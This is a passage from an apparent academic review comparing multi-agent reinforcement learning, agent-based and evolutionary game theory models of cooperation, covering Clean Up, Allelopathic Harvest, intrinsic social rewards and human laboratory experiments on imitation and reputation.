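Allelopathic Harvest, a game that Köster and colleagues studied in 2020, provides better evidence that ease of learning can determine which solution agents reach. In this game, 24 agents share 685 berry plants of five colours. Berries ripen much faster when more plants have the same colour, and agents can change the colour of an unripe berry. Each agent earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. All agents therefore benefit if the group settles on one colour, but their favourite colours differ.

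In one experiment, four groups of six agents each had a different favourite berry colour. The researchers made one colour more than twice as bright as the rest, and that colour became established. According to Hertz and colleagues, brighter objects put larger numbers into an agent's neural network, so the agent learns about them faster. A berry's brightness didn't affect its value, so payoffs alone can't explain the choice. The experiment shows that a difference in ease of learning can decide between solutions that are otherwise equally good, but it doesn't show that turn taking is easier to learn than territories.

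When 11 of the 24 agents preferred red, some agents that preferred other colours eventually learned to plant red too. But no group that started with mixed colours reached the best outcome. Once about 58% of the plants were the same colour, agents gained more by eating than by planting and left further planting to others.

Köster and colleagues compare these conventions to the common rhythm that two rowers find through practice. Such habits are slow to change. In another experiment, the mix of tastes varied by chance from one episode to the next, but agents did not learn to switch to whichever colour had the most supporters, even though they could have gained by doing so. The fishers of Alanya, by contrast, agreed to reverse the direction of their rotation every January. Agents that relied only on habit would need many years to learn this.

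### Practice in rival models

Some agent-based models included individual practice long before researchers applied deep reinforcement learning to social dilemmas. Wilson, Yan and Wilson (2007), in *The precursors of governance in the Maine lobster fishery*, simulated fishers who compete to find lobsters and sometimes cut one another's traps. Each fisher learns through a classifier system, a set of rules linking conditions to actions that changes with experience. Prosocial World's *The Evolution Of Self-Organization In A Small, Complex, Economy* (2013) explains how this works in a later version of the model:

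1. A fisher starts with random rules and a few traps in random places.
2. It begins to associate certain conditions with good or poor catches.
3. It moves its traps in search of conditions that might produce a better catch.
4. By repeating this, it gradually builds a set of rules that tend to produce higher catches.

The process resembles natural selection, but the rules evolve within a single fisher. It counts as practice rather than inherited change because the same fisher gets better at finding lobsters through its own attempts.

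In the 2007 model, fishers formed small groups with clear boundaries and learned to show restraint towards neighbours but not outsiders. Yan (2007) reports in *Agent-Based Modeling with Classifier System* that the model's patterns closely matched observations of 988,000 trap placements by 44 fishers. In the later version, when all fishers could communicate accurately, they formed no lasting groups and adapted quickly. When accurate information from strangers was expensive, they formed persistent small groups and adapted more slowly.

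An advocate of MARL could reply that this model counts as MARL, since several agents in a shared world learn by trial and error to catch more. But if every agent-based model whose agents practise counts as MARL, the claim that only MARL represents practice is true by definition and therefore uninformative about rival methods.

More recent fishery models also include learning. *Modelling Adaptive and Anticipatory Human Decision-Making in Complex Human-Environment Systems* describes fishers who learn, compare themselves with others and have a threshold for a satisfactory income. The modellers based these mechanisms on psychological research and added them to POSEIDON, an existing fisheries model.

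Evolutionary game theory has its own forms of individual updating. One is aspiration learning, in which a person who earns less than they hope for becomes more likely to switch strategy. A common version is

$$p_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(A - \pi)}}$$

where $A$ is the payoff the person aspires to, $\pi$ is the payoff they received and $b$ is how strongly they respond to the difference. Take the earlier public goods game, with groups of five, a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 3. If two people cooperate, each of them earns 0.2. With an aspiration of 0.5 and $b = 5$, each cooperator switches with a probability of about 82%. If all five cooperate, each earns 2 and almost never switches. The rule requires no information about anyone else's payoff.

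Couto and colleagues used another rule, introspection dynamics, in which people compare their payoff with what a different strategy would have earned. People learn individually under this rule, but they don't try the alternative.

Neither rule improves a player's skill. A player who aims badly becomes a perfect cleaner as soon as they switch from "eat" to "clean". A modeller could add "clean badly" and "clean well" as separate strategies, but would then have to program how players move from one to the other.

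Evolutionary game theory and agent-based models can also represent individuals learning through practice which strategy works best. The claim that these methods lack practice is much stronger for skills that agents build from small movements, and for skills that depend on one another. Hertz and colleagues give the example of a simulated economy in which each skill became useful only after agents had learned the ones before it. Agents first learned to grow fruit to eat, then to grow the kind they were best at producing and trade it for the kind they preferred. Once others were trading, some agents could stop growing fruit and live as merchants, profiting from differences in price between places.

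### Agents' training and people's experience

MARL agents learn through practice, but not necessarily as people do. In the Clean Up study, each artificial agent trained for 100 million steps, while each person played 28,000 steps (14 episodes of 2,000) in about half an hour. At that pace, a person would need about 69 days without a break to complete an agent's training.

People and agents also started with different knowledge. The agents' networks began with random parameters, so the agents had to learn what an apple was and how to move. People completed six tutorials, which taught them how to move and clean, how pollution affects apples and what fines cost. They also had a lifetime of experience seeing, moving and dealing with others.

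Hertz and colleagues regard learning from scratch as an advantage, because agents learn about each task from experience and the modeller doesn't have to decide what they already know. Modellers can therefore use much the same agent in many different worlds. On this view, an agent's training represents everything a person has learned before and during the experiment, so it is unfair to compare the agent's 100 million steps with only the half hour a person spends in the experiment.

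This is a reasonable defence of using trained agents to predict what experienced people will do, but a much weaker defence of training as a model of how people learn. People can apply what they know from other activities to Clean Up, whereas the agents have no experience of anything else. Hughes and colleagues also compared people with agents that had already finished training, and similar behaviour at that point does not show that the two learned in a similar way.

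The difference matters for the taboo experiment because adults already know how to recognise a rule-breaker and express disapproval, so an extra pointless rule might give them little useful practice. Young children, who are still learning to do this, would be a better comparison for the agents. Researchers could also train agents on many other games first and then measure what they learn about a new one in 28,000 steps. This would bring the agents' experience closer to people's, but by choosing the earlier games, the modeller would again be deciding what the agents know at the start.

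## What counts as the emergence of cooperation

Nothing that a modeller gives agents at the start can count as their own discovery later. Cooperation emerges, in the sense used here, when a group shows a cooperative pattern that the modeller did not write into its members. This is a matter of degree, because every model supplies some ingredients of cooperation and leaves others open. A modeller could build Clean Up in any of these ways:

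| What the modeller supplies | What can still emerge |
|---|---|
| A rule that makes every agent clean whenever the river is dirty | Where and when agents crowd together |
| "Clean" and "eat" as options, and a rule for copying success | The share of people who clean |
| A rule for cleaning if enough others do | How many agents end up cleaning, and how soon |
| A map, a cleaning tool, a reward for apples and a dislike of inequality | The routine of going to the river and cleaning it, and who does this when |
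| The same map, tool and reward, but no added motive | The same routine, and also the willingness to carry it out |

In evolutionary game theory, the modeller usually supplies "cooperate" as an option and explains why it spreads or dies out. In a theory-driven model, the modeller supplies a decision rule and explains the pattern that follows, such as the patchwork of planting schedules in Bali. In MARL, the modeller supplies a world and rewards, and must also explain how agents learn to cooperate. Barfuss and colleagues draw a similar contrast between models in which cooperation is already available and models in which agents must learn it.

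Even in MARL, agents start with some of the means to cooperate. In Clean Up, a single action removes pollution, so agents have to discover when and where to use the cleaning tool, but not how to make one.

### Recognising cooperation when no action has that label

Researchers have to classify whole sequences of actions as cooperation or defection afterwards, by their effect on payoffs, because an action such as a step to the left is neither on its own.

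A common tool for this is the Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows what one player earns by cooperating, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and by defecting, $R_d(\ell)$, when $\ell$ of the other players cooperate. For the earlier public goods game, with groups of five, a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 3, the values are:

| Others who cooperate ($\ell$) | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
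|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Plotted as lines, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting both rise, and the payoff for defecting is always 0.4 higher. In Clean Up, the lines cross for human players, who did better by cleaning when nobody else cleaned and by eating when everyone else cleaned.

To draw the diagram for artificial agents, researchers need some that cooperate and some that defect. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues created defectors for Clean Up by disabling their cleaning tools, and gave the other agents a small group reward to encourage them to clean. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues trained some agents to share rewards and others to keep their own, then mixed the two types in groups.

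In a seven-player version of Clean Up, the group's total reward jumped when the number of cooperators rose from one to two, because one agent cannot clean the river faster than pollution builds up. The agents labelled defectors also cleaned the river, but usually later than the cooperators, when it was dirtier.

Willis and colleagues also found that a game designed as a dilemma may not be one. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater 1 point, or green ones, which give 2 points split equally among all five. Red is the selfish choice in the short term, since a green mushroom gives its eater only 0.4 points. But eating either colour makes more of that colour grow, so an agent that eats green also benefits later, when others eat green.

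The Schelling diagram showed that agents were generally better off with the cooperative policies. Agents that started training in a group of five still ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of green ones came too late for them to connect it to their choice. Agents learned to eat green mushrooms only when training began with one player and added the others gradually. A modeller who saw only the agents that started in a group of five could have mistaken their failure to learn for a conflict of interest.

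### What cleaning costs the cleaner

In a 2025 experiment with people, Hughes and colleagues also used two regressions to test for a social dilemma. Within groups, each step of cleaning above the group's average was associated with 0.97 fewer apples relative to the group's average apple count. Between groups, each extra step in average cleaning was associated with 3.69 more apples per player. Cleaning therefore appears to harm the individual who does it and benefit the group.

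The size of the individual cost is less obvious. Suppose one of five players cleans for 10 more steps, the others change nothing, and both relationships are causal:

1. The group's average cleaning rises by 2 steps, so its average harvest rises by 2 × 3.69, or 7.4 apples.
2. The cleaner is now 8 steps further above the average, and loses 8 × 0.97, or 7.8 apples, relative to it. Overall, the cleaner loses about 0.4 apples.
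3. Each of the other four is now 2 steps further below the average, and gains 1.9 apples relative to it. Overall, each gains about 9.3.

The group gains about 37 apples, while the cleaner loses less than half an apple. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, the cleaner might gain slightly. The within-group regression shows that cleaners earn less than their companions, but it does not show that they would have earned more by cleaning less.

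The same pattern can appear without a dilemma. In a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 6, each contribution of 1 leaves the contributor 0.2 better off. Yet the within-group slope would be −1 and the between-group slope +5, the same signs as in Clean Up. The Schelling diagram is a better test because it compares one player's payoffs from cooperating and defecting while the number of other cooperators stays the same.

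### Motives added to the reward

Agents rewarded only for their own apples usually fail to keep the river clean. Since 2018, researchers have tried several intrinsic rewards to change this.

Hughes and colleagues began with inequity aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain people's choices in simple games. It replaces player $i$'s payoff $r_i$ with

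$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

$B_i$ is the average amount by which the other players are ahead of player $i$, counting zero for anyone who is not ahead. $A_i$ is the corresponding average for how far player $i$ is ahead of the others. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much a player dislikes being behind, which the researchers liken to envy, and $\beta_i$ sets how much a player dislikes being ahead, which they liken to guilt. Since agents eat apples at different times, the comparison uses a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less over time.

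The strongest results came with an envy weight of $\alpha = 5$ and a guilt weight of $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose one agent's running total is 3 and each of the other four has 1. While that gap lasts, the leader loses 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per step to guilt, or one apple every ten steps, and each of the others loses 5 × 2/4 = 2.5 per step to envy.

In Clean Up, guilt led two of five agents to clean consistently, because a cleaner river lets others eat more and so narrows the gap in reward. Envy did not increase cleaning. In Harvest, an orchard where overharvesting stops apples from regrowing, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could sustain the apples by fining those who took too many. The group lost a large part of its reward to these fines. Guilt avoided that loss but worked only if most agents felt it, because others could exploit the guilty ones.

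Social value orientation, another motive from psychology, is how much someone cares about their own outcome relative to others'. In 2020, Kevin McKee and others gave it to agents, which sought a particular ratio between their own average reward and everyone else's. According to Hughes and colleagues, groups with mixed preferences earned more in Clean Up than groups whose members all had the same preference.

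Mohamed and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the added reward is proportional to

$$\cos\phi \cdot x_{\text{own}} + \sin\phi \cdot \bar{x}_{\text{others}}$$

Here $x_{\text{own}}$ is the agent's running total of rewards and $\bar{x}_{\text{others}}$ is the average of the others' totals. At $\phi = 0°$ only the agent's own total counts, at 30° the others' average counts a bit more than half as much as its own total, and at 45° the two count equally.

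In 2019, Natasha Jaques and others instead gave agents extra reward when their actions had a large effect on what other agents did next. This social influence reward also led to cooperation in Clean Up, although it was not based on anyone's welfare.

### What newer tests found

In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues compared inequity aversion, social value orientation and pure benevolence, which rewards an agent whenever the others do well. They found that a group could have a high total harvest even when it divided the work very unequally. In Clean Up, benevolent agents that could see one another's rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 in total. But the two poorest of the five agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

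Inequity aversion was also sensitive to its settings. In Clean Up, agents with a strong guilt penalty stopped eating because anyone who had just eaten appeared far ahead of those cleaning. In a seven-player harvesting game, envious agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another heavily, and the group's total reward fell to about −1,900. Envy had helped in the similar 2018 game, but the two studies used different learning algorithms and group sizes, so no single difference explains the change.

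People usually cannot see exactly how rewarding an experience is for someone else. To avoid assuming that agents can, Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn what earned it reward and use this to estimate how well others were doing. When inequity-averse agents also considered what others could expect to earn later, each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Their total harvest was about 12% below that of the benevolent group.

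This success depended on seeing the whole map. When each agent saw only the 15 by 15 squares around it, cooperation based on inequity aversion collapsed. Estimates of others' current rewards were still accurate, but estimates of their future rewards were misleading because each agent's view covered a different area. Benevolent agents still cooperated when they used the estimates in their policy updates rather than in their rewards.

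### Does an added motive assume the answer?

If a modeller makes agents care about others and they then cooperate, the result may seem circular. Hughes and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2018 of agents that maximise the whole group's reward, saying this approach "assumes away the problem" of how individuals become altruistic. Inequity aversion is less direct, but it also makes an agent's reward depend on how others fare.

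Willis and colleagues measured how much weight agents must give to others' rewards before they cooperate fully. Each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With seven agents, cooperation in Clean Up required $s$ to be at most about 0.25 to 0.29. At 0.25, each of the other six receives 0.125 of every apple, so another's apple counts half as much to an agent as its own. The group's reward was 4,613 at $s = 0.25$ and 3,646 at $s = 0.33$, where another's apple counts a third as much. Full cooperation therefore requires the modeller to make each agent's reward depend substantially on the others' rewards.

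One defence is that behavioural economists do the same. Hertz and colleagues explain that when people do not maximise their own earnings in experiments, researchers can revise their assumptions about what people value, as Fehr and Schmidt did. The revision is reasonable if the newly assumed motive also explains behaviour in other situations.

Hughes and colleagues tested this in three games with two agents in separate rooms. Selfish agents never pressed a button that gave the other agent apples, but guilty agents did, even when the apples came from their own supply. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, although they gained nothing. People behave similarly in the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give a stranger, and most give between 10% and 50%.

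These tests support inequity aversion as a plausible human motive, but not the particular weights, which the researchers chose because they worked best in the simulations. The precedent also doesn't explain where the motive comes from. The model can still explain how the motive leads to cleaning, because the inequity formula doesn't mention the river and agents have to discover that cleaning narrows the gap. Agents have less to discover in the 2025 study, where the reputation reward depends directly on how much each agent cleans.

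### A nudge to exploration

Hughes and colleagues argue that an intrinsic reward may mainly help agents discover cleaning. In their 2025 model, the intrinsic reward could only reduce an agent's total reward, and by the end of training it was small compared with the reward from apples. They conclude that the agents did not clean purely out of altruism, and that the intrinsic reward encouraged the group to explore behaviour it would not otherwise have tried.

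A small penalty at the end of training is weak evidence that agents would cooperate without the threat of one. When a fine for illegal parking works well, few people pay it, but drivers may start parking illegally again if the city abolishes it. Agents may also keep cleaning because they would be penalized if they stopped.

When Hughes and colleagues (2018) delayed the penalty for inequality, it no longer helped. They infer that the penalty works as an early warning, which lets agents learn from an immediate loss rather than from damage that appears much later. But a delay would also weaken the penalty as an incentive, since agents could no longer tell what had caused it. The experiment therefore shows that timing matters, but not whether the penalty works by aiding exploration or by acting as an incentive.

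Willis and colleagues' training method comes closer to a test. They first taught a single agent to clean and harvest, then added other agents that all kept their own rewards. In one recorded group of seven, three agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared and returned only when the apples ran out. After they learned to share rewards, one cleaned full-time and ate no apples. Agents that already know how to clean therefore do some cleaning out of self-interest, but need a further incentive to clean enough.

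A direct test would be to remove the intrinsic reward after agents had learned to cooperate and let them continue learning. If they kept cleaning just as much, the reward would have mattered only for exploration, whereas a decline in cleaning would mean they had needed it as a continuing incentive.

### Motives that evolve

The modeller can also let motives evolve instead of choosing them. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) gave agents a small reward network that converted everyone's recent rewards into an intrinsic reward. Agents learned to act by reinforcement learning, while mutation and selection slowly changed the reward networks.

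They drew groups of five from a population of 50 and compared several forms of selection. In Clean Up, the results were:

| Reward network | How agents met | Group reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | At random | About zero |
| None | Cooperative agents with one another | About zero |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's own reward | At random | About zero |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's own reward | Cooperative agents with one another | Very high |
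| One for the whole group, selected by the group's total reward | At random | As high as with hand-written inequity aversion |

Useful concern for others evolved only when cooperative agents met mainly one another, or when the whole group shared a motive and selection depended on the group's success. It did not evolve when agents met at random and selection depended only on individual success. In Clean Up, the shared network that evolved was simple and roughly made agents value others' rewards, while the one for Harvest was more complex.

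This shows that the modeller doesn't have to write the motive by hand, but cooperation now depends largely on the form of selection. When all five agents in a group share a network, none can gain by being more selfish than the others, because they all have the same motive. In the version where cooperative agents met mainly one another, the modellers defined cooperativeness in Clean Up as the number of steps an agent spent cleaning. Both versions also let agents see one another's rewards exactly.

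Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm that spreads when groups holding it prosper. This could explain human motives only if competition between groups was strong enough. The simulation cannot show that it was, but researchers could look for signs of such competition in historical evidence.

### Norms that grow out of punishment

A group might also develop a norm of cooperation through sanctions, without anyone specifying what the norm should require. Vinitsky and colleagues show how this could happen with agents that learn from public punishments what the group disapproves of and have a built-in motive to punish it too. When one agent is in range of another, firing a beam at it counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval.

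Early in training, agents explore and punish partly by chance. If they happen to punish one kind of behaviour slightly more often, others learn to expect this and join in. This bandwagon effect discourages free-riding and pushes agents to cooperate in the same way. It helped groups in two complex social dilemmas earn more.

The content of the norm therefore emerges, but the modellers decide which actions count as punishment. They also make agents change colour according to their recent behaviour, which makes some kinds of conduct easy to judge. A community that can't see who has fished at night would lack this information.

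A bandwagon can also form behind a useless or harmful norm. Hughes and colleagues suggest adding selection between groups, so that groups whose norms reduce welfare lose to other groups. This could favour a norm of cleaning the river, but it would again rely on the assumption about group selection that the evolved motives depend on.

### Cooperation from self-interest alone

Some recent models do not add a motive. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents learn both how to judge others and how to treat those with different reputations, using only the rewards in the environment. Reputation norms emerged together with cooperation on several kinds of social network. The modellers still supply a system for passing on judgements, but agents learn which judgements to make.

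*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies how an agent that learns only from its own reward can both resist exploitation and induce cooperation from a partner that would otherwise defect. In a 2018 approach, the agent learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, then switches between them according to its partner's behaviour, as in tit-for-tat.

The conditions that Geng and colleagues derived also do not require agents to care about others. Repeated encounters, reputations or a deteriorating resource can make cooperation rewarding for a learner that gives enough weight to the future. These models make assumptions about the situation rather than the agents' motives. Researchers can often check these assumptions in the field, for instance by finding out whether the same fishers meet every day.

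Geng and colleagues also warn that cooperation among self-interested learners can be a mistake. They studied Q-learners in a game played only once, where cooperating costs $c$ and gives the other player $b$, so defecting always pays more. Learners that start with sufficiently optimistic estimates can nevertheless keep cooperating most of the time if their exploration rate $\varepsilon$, the probability of choosing at random, satisfies

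$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b}$$

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the limit is about 55%. Below it, agents may explore too little to correct their estimates and discover that defecting yields a higher payoff. A high rate of cooperation therefore does not by itself show that self-interest supports it. Researchers also need to check whether an agent would earn more by defecting, and whether cooperation persists when agents explore more.

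## Evidence from people in laboratory games

Imitation, fixed rules and reinforcement learning can all produce the same level of cooperation in a simulation, so we can't tell from that level which of them describes people. Experiments give better evidence when they record each choice and what the person knew at the time.

### Whether people copy success

Zheng and colleagues state in their 2026 review that imitation can account for about 62% of people's strategic choices. The figure comes from an experiment with 400 biology students, which Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) describe in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*.

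The students played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds in groups of 16. Each had four neighbours on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges were joined. In every round, a student either cooperated with all four neighbours or defected against all four. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, the students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. Students in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while the computer reshuffled neighbours within the other ten groups every round.

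At the start, 62% of choices in the groups with fixed neighbours fitted a rule called "imitate the best", in which people adopt the strategy that earned the most among themselves and their neighbours. The share of choices that didn't fit the rule shrank by about 4% of its size per round, from 38% to around 15% by the end.

A choice can also fit the rule by chance, because with only two options, someone who chooses at random will match the best neighbour about half the time. If 38% of choices went against the rule, roughly another 38% probably matched it by chance, which leaves 1 − 2 × 0.38, or 24%, as real imitation. Traulsen and colleagues use this smaller share in their simulations. The same calculation puts real imitation at about 70% by the end of the game.

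Even the later figure is doubtful. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found that defection was almost always the most profitable strategy in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to be imitating. To estimate how much this contributed to the match, they kept each student's choices but assigned random neighbours 10,000 times. The real match, about 75%, was only slightly higher than with random neighbours, although the difference was statistically significant.

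A similar problem arose in an experiment in Madrid, which had fewer people but a larger grid. According to *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, 169 engineering students played on a grid with eight neighbours each. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports that more than 70% of actions fitted "imitate the best". It also reports that simulated players who followed this rule on the same grid ended up with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation, neither of which happened among the students.

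People also changed strategy when none of their neighbours was using the other one. In the 2010 experiment, defectors surrounded by four defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by four cooperators defected 28% of the time, though only 45 such cases arose. Most imitation models assume that random changes are much rarer.

Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi rule to the data, comparing each student with the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite choice. With payoffs in euros, the strength of selection was about 1.2. A student would switch about 77% of the time if that neighbour had earned €1 more, and half the time if both had earned the same. Results derived for weak selection may not always apply to selection this strong.

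Cooperation started at about 70% and then declined with both fixed and reshuffled neighbours, with no significant difference between the two. Stable clusters of cooperators did not form. When Grujić and colleagues simulated the rules they had fitted to the students' choices, a grid didn't help cooperation even in much larger populations. In the grid models of Nowak and May, location protects cooperators because players always copy success, but these students copied it too inconsistently for clusters to survive.

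### Hiding what neighbours earn

A more direct test of whether people copy successful neighbours is to hide the neighbours' earnings, since people can't copy success they can't see. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) used this test with 144 people in nine groups of 16, who played 50 rounds on the same kind of grid. Eighty of them saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned, and the other 64 saw only the choices. Players earned 5 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 6 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

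In both versions, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds. Individuals' cooperation rates and earnings did not differ significantly between the versions. A researcher who measured only these outcomes would conclude that neighbours' earnings don't matter.

The individual choices suggest otherwise. In Grujić and Lenaerts's fitted model, people who had earned the same as their neighbours switched strategy about 29% of the time, whether or not they could see their neighbours' earnings. People who had earned 10 points less switched about 44% of the time when they could see those earnings and 35% when they could not.

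The information therefore seems to affect who switches, as payoff-biased imitation predicts. But the analysis treats each choice as independent, although the same people chose repeatedly and influenced their neighbours. With only nine independent groups, the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values imply. Grujić and Lenaerts also acknowledge that seeing a large gap might provoke an emotional reaction rather than a decision to copy.

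People who couldn't see their neighbours' earnings were also more likely to switch when they had fallen behind. They had no direct way of knowing they were behind, so they were probably responding to their own low earnings.

### Moody conditional cooperation

In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared three experiments and found no significant evidence that people imitate the best neighbour or follow rules that compare two players' payoffs. All three instead supported a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected are no more likely to cooperate when many neighbours did, and in the 2010 data they were less likely to.

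The behaviour of the defectors is hard to explain as a wish to return other people's cooperation. It makes more sense if people judge a choice by what it earned them, as in aspiration learning. With the payoffs from the 2020 experiment, someone with $k$ cooperating neighbours earns $5k$ by cooperating and $5k + 4$ by defecting. If that person aspires to 5 points per round and responds to the gap between aspiration and earnings with a strength of 0.1, the chance of cooperating in the next round is:

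| Cooperating neighbours | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 52% |
| 2 | 62% | 29% |
| 4 | 82% | 13% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show the moody pattern. Cooperators and defectors both earn a lot when their neighbours cooperate, so cooperators continue to cooperate and defectors continue to defect, without needing to know what anyone else did. Takahiro Ezaki and others made this argument in 2016, using a reinforcement learning model with an aspiration level.

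Maxwell Burton-Chellew and others reached a related conclusion about public goods games in 2015. They found that people's choices were best explained, of the rules they compared, by one in which people try to increase their own income. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the experimenters made the consequences of contributing clearer, so some of it may have come from confusion.

These results count against payoff-biased imitation as a full account of how people adjust, and they support learning from one's own earnings. They support MARL less strongly, because the learner in the table has two options, no foresight and no map to explore, and because evolutionary game theory already includes aspiration learning. A modeller could also write the moody pattern directly into a theory-driven agent. Zheng and colleagues, who favour reinforcement learning, acknowledge that its basic principles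 need more direct experimental testing and that other models of limited rationality may reproduce the same behaviour. They call for systematic comparisons of how well different learning rules fit.

### The same game for people and agents

Experiments with two choices can't test the main attraction of MARL, that agents build cooperation from many small actions. Testing this requires people and agents to play a game such as Clean Up. Hughes and colleagues (2025) note that many MARL studies had used Clean Up, but none had validated their results against people. Their paper reports the same experiment and statistics as *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

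The participants were 120 people from University College London's psychology participant pool, with an average age of 21.5. They played in 24 groups of five and received £15 plus half a penny per point. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions:

- **Identifiable.** Every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned.
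- **Anonymous.** All the other players had the same colour, and the screen showed only the participant's own bar.

Half the groups began with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one. The researchers chose to study reputation partly because they could switch it on and off within an hour, whereas they couldn't easily change how much someone dislikes inequality.

The researchers trained a separate population of 120 artificial agents for each condition. They then divided each population at random into 24 groups of five, which played seven episodes without further learning. Each episode began with a clean river and a full orchard, as it did for people.

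### A reward for reputation

Agents earned points mainly from apples, but each also received an intrinsic reward that depended on how its cleaning compared with the group's:

$$r_i = -\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c},\, 0)$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's recent cleaning and $\bar{c}$ is the group average. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for cleaning less than average, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for cleaning more. The researchers drew $\alpha$ at random between 2.4 and 3.0 for each agent, and $\beta$ between 0.16 and 0.20. The penalty for cleaning less than average is therefore about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount.

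The formula comes from the theory of competitive altruism, in which people try to appear more generous than others because a good reputation brings benefits later. The small penalty for being ahead represents a dislike of being exploited.

The program tracks each agent's recent cleaning as a running total. At each step, it multiplies the total by 0.97 and adds 1 if the agent has just cleaned, so a step of cleaning counts for half as much after about 23 steps. If one agent cleans for ten steps in a row while the other four do nothing, its total rises from 0 to about 8.75, and the group average rises to 1.75. With typical weights, each idle agent then loses about 4.7 points per step, and the cleaner loses about 1.3. An apple is worth only 1 point, so the idle agents have a strong incentive to catch up.

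In the anonymous condition, the researchers added substantial noise to the information about cleaning, so an agent could not reliably tell whether it had cleaned more or less than the others.

### How much people and agents cleaned

Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. The table shows averages per episode, with cleaning and points added up over the whole group:

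| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Points | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

All eight differences between the conditions were statistically significant. Each measure changed in the same direction for people as for agents, which is the main evidence for the model.

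Identifiability had a much larger effect on agents than on people. Identifiable people cleaned 18% more than anonymous people and earned 25% more points, while identifiable agents cleaned 41% more than anonymous ones and earned 78% more points. The model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

Many people playing Clean Up kept cleaning even when others couldn't tell who was doing it. Anonymous groups did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points. They averaged 982 points, whereas five players who all mostly ate would have collected about 550 apples between them, judging by the experiment's average payoffs. Hughes and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation in the game.

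### Whether people took turns

The turn-taking score depends on the order in which players enter the river. Each entry gets a value based on how many turns others have taken since the entering player's last turn. The value is 1 for none, 0.75 for one, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for four or more. The score is one minus the average of these values. It is 0 if one player takes every turn and 1 if all five rotate perfectly.

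A score above zero doesn't necessarily mean that players are taking turns. Suppose each entry is equally likely to be by any of the five players, regardless of who went last. Over a long sequence, the expected score is

$$1 - 0.2\left(1 + 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.25 \times 0.8^3\right) \approx 0.59$$

People's average scores, 0.58 and 0.62, are close to this. The agents' score of 0.75 in the identifiable condition is well above it.

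People's scores could also have risen because they shared the trips more evenly. If the five players make 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the trips in random order, the expected score is about 0.56. Equal shares would raise it to 0.59 without any rotation, a gain more than half as large as the one seen among people. Hughes and colleagues compare the two conditions with each other but not with a random order. Their data are good evidence that identifiable agents rotated, but weak evidence that people typically did.

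Some human groups seem to have rotated, since one published example has a score of 0.78. Groups with higher scores also tended to earn more. In a statistical analysis, turn taking accounted for about 71 of the 245 extra points that people earned when they were identifiable, and for 124 of the 265 extra points that agents earned. But the analysis doesn't separate the effect of the order of the trips from the effect of the amount of cleaning, which also rose.

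Other experiments provide clearer evidence that people can rotate. Hertz and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which participants rotated between locations when some areas were more productive, or when they had unequal access to a shared resource, as farmers along an irrigation canal do.

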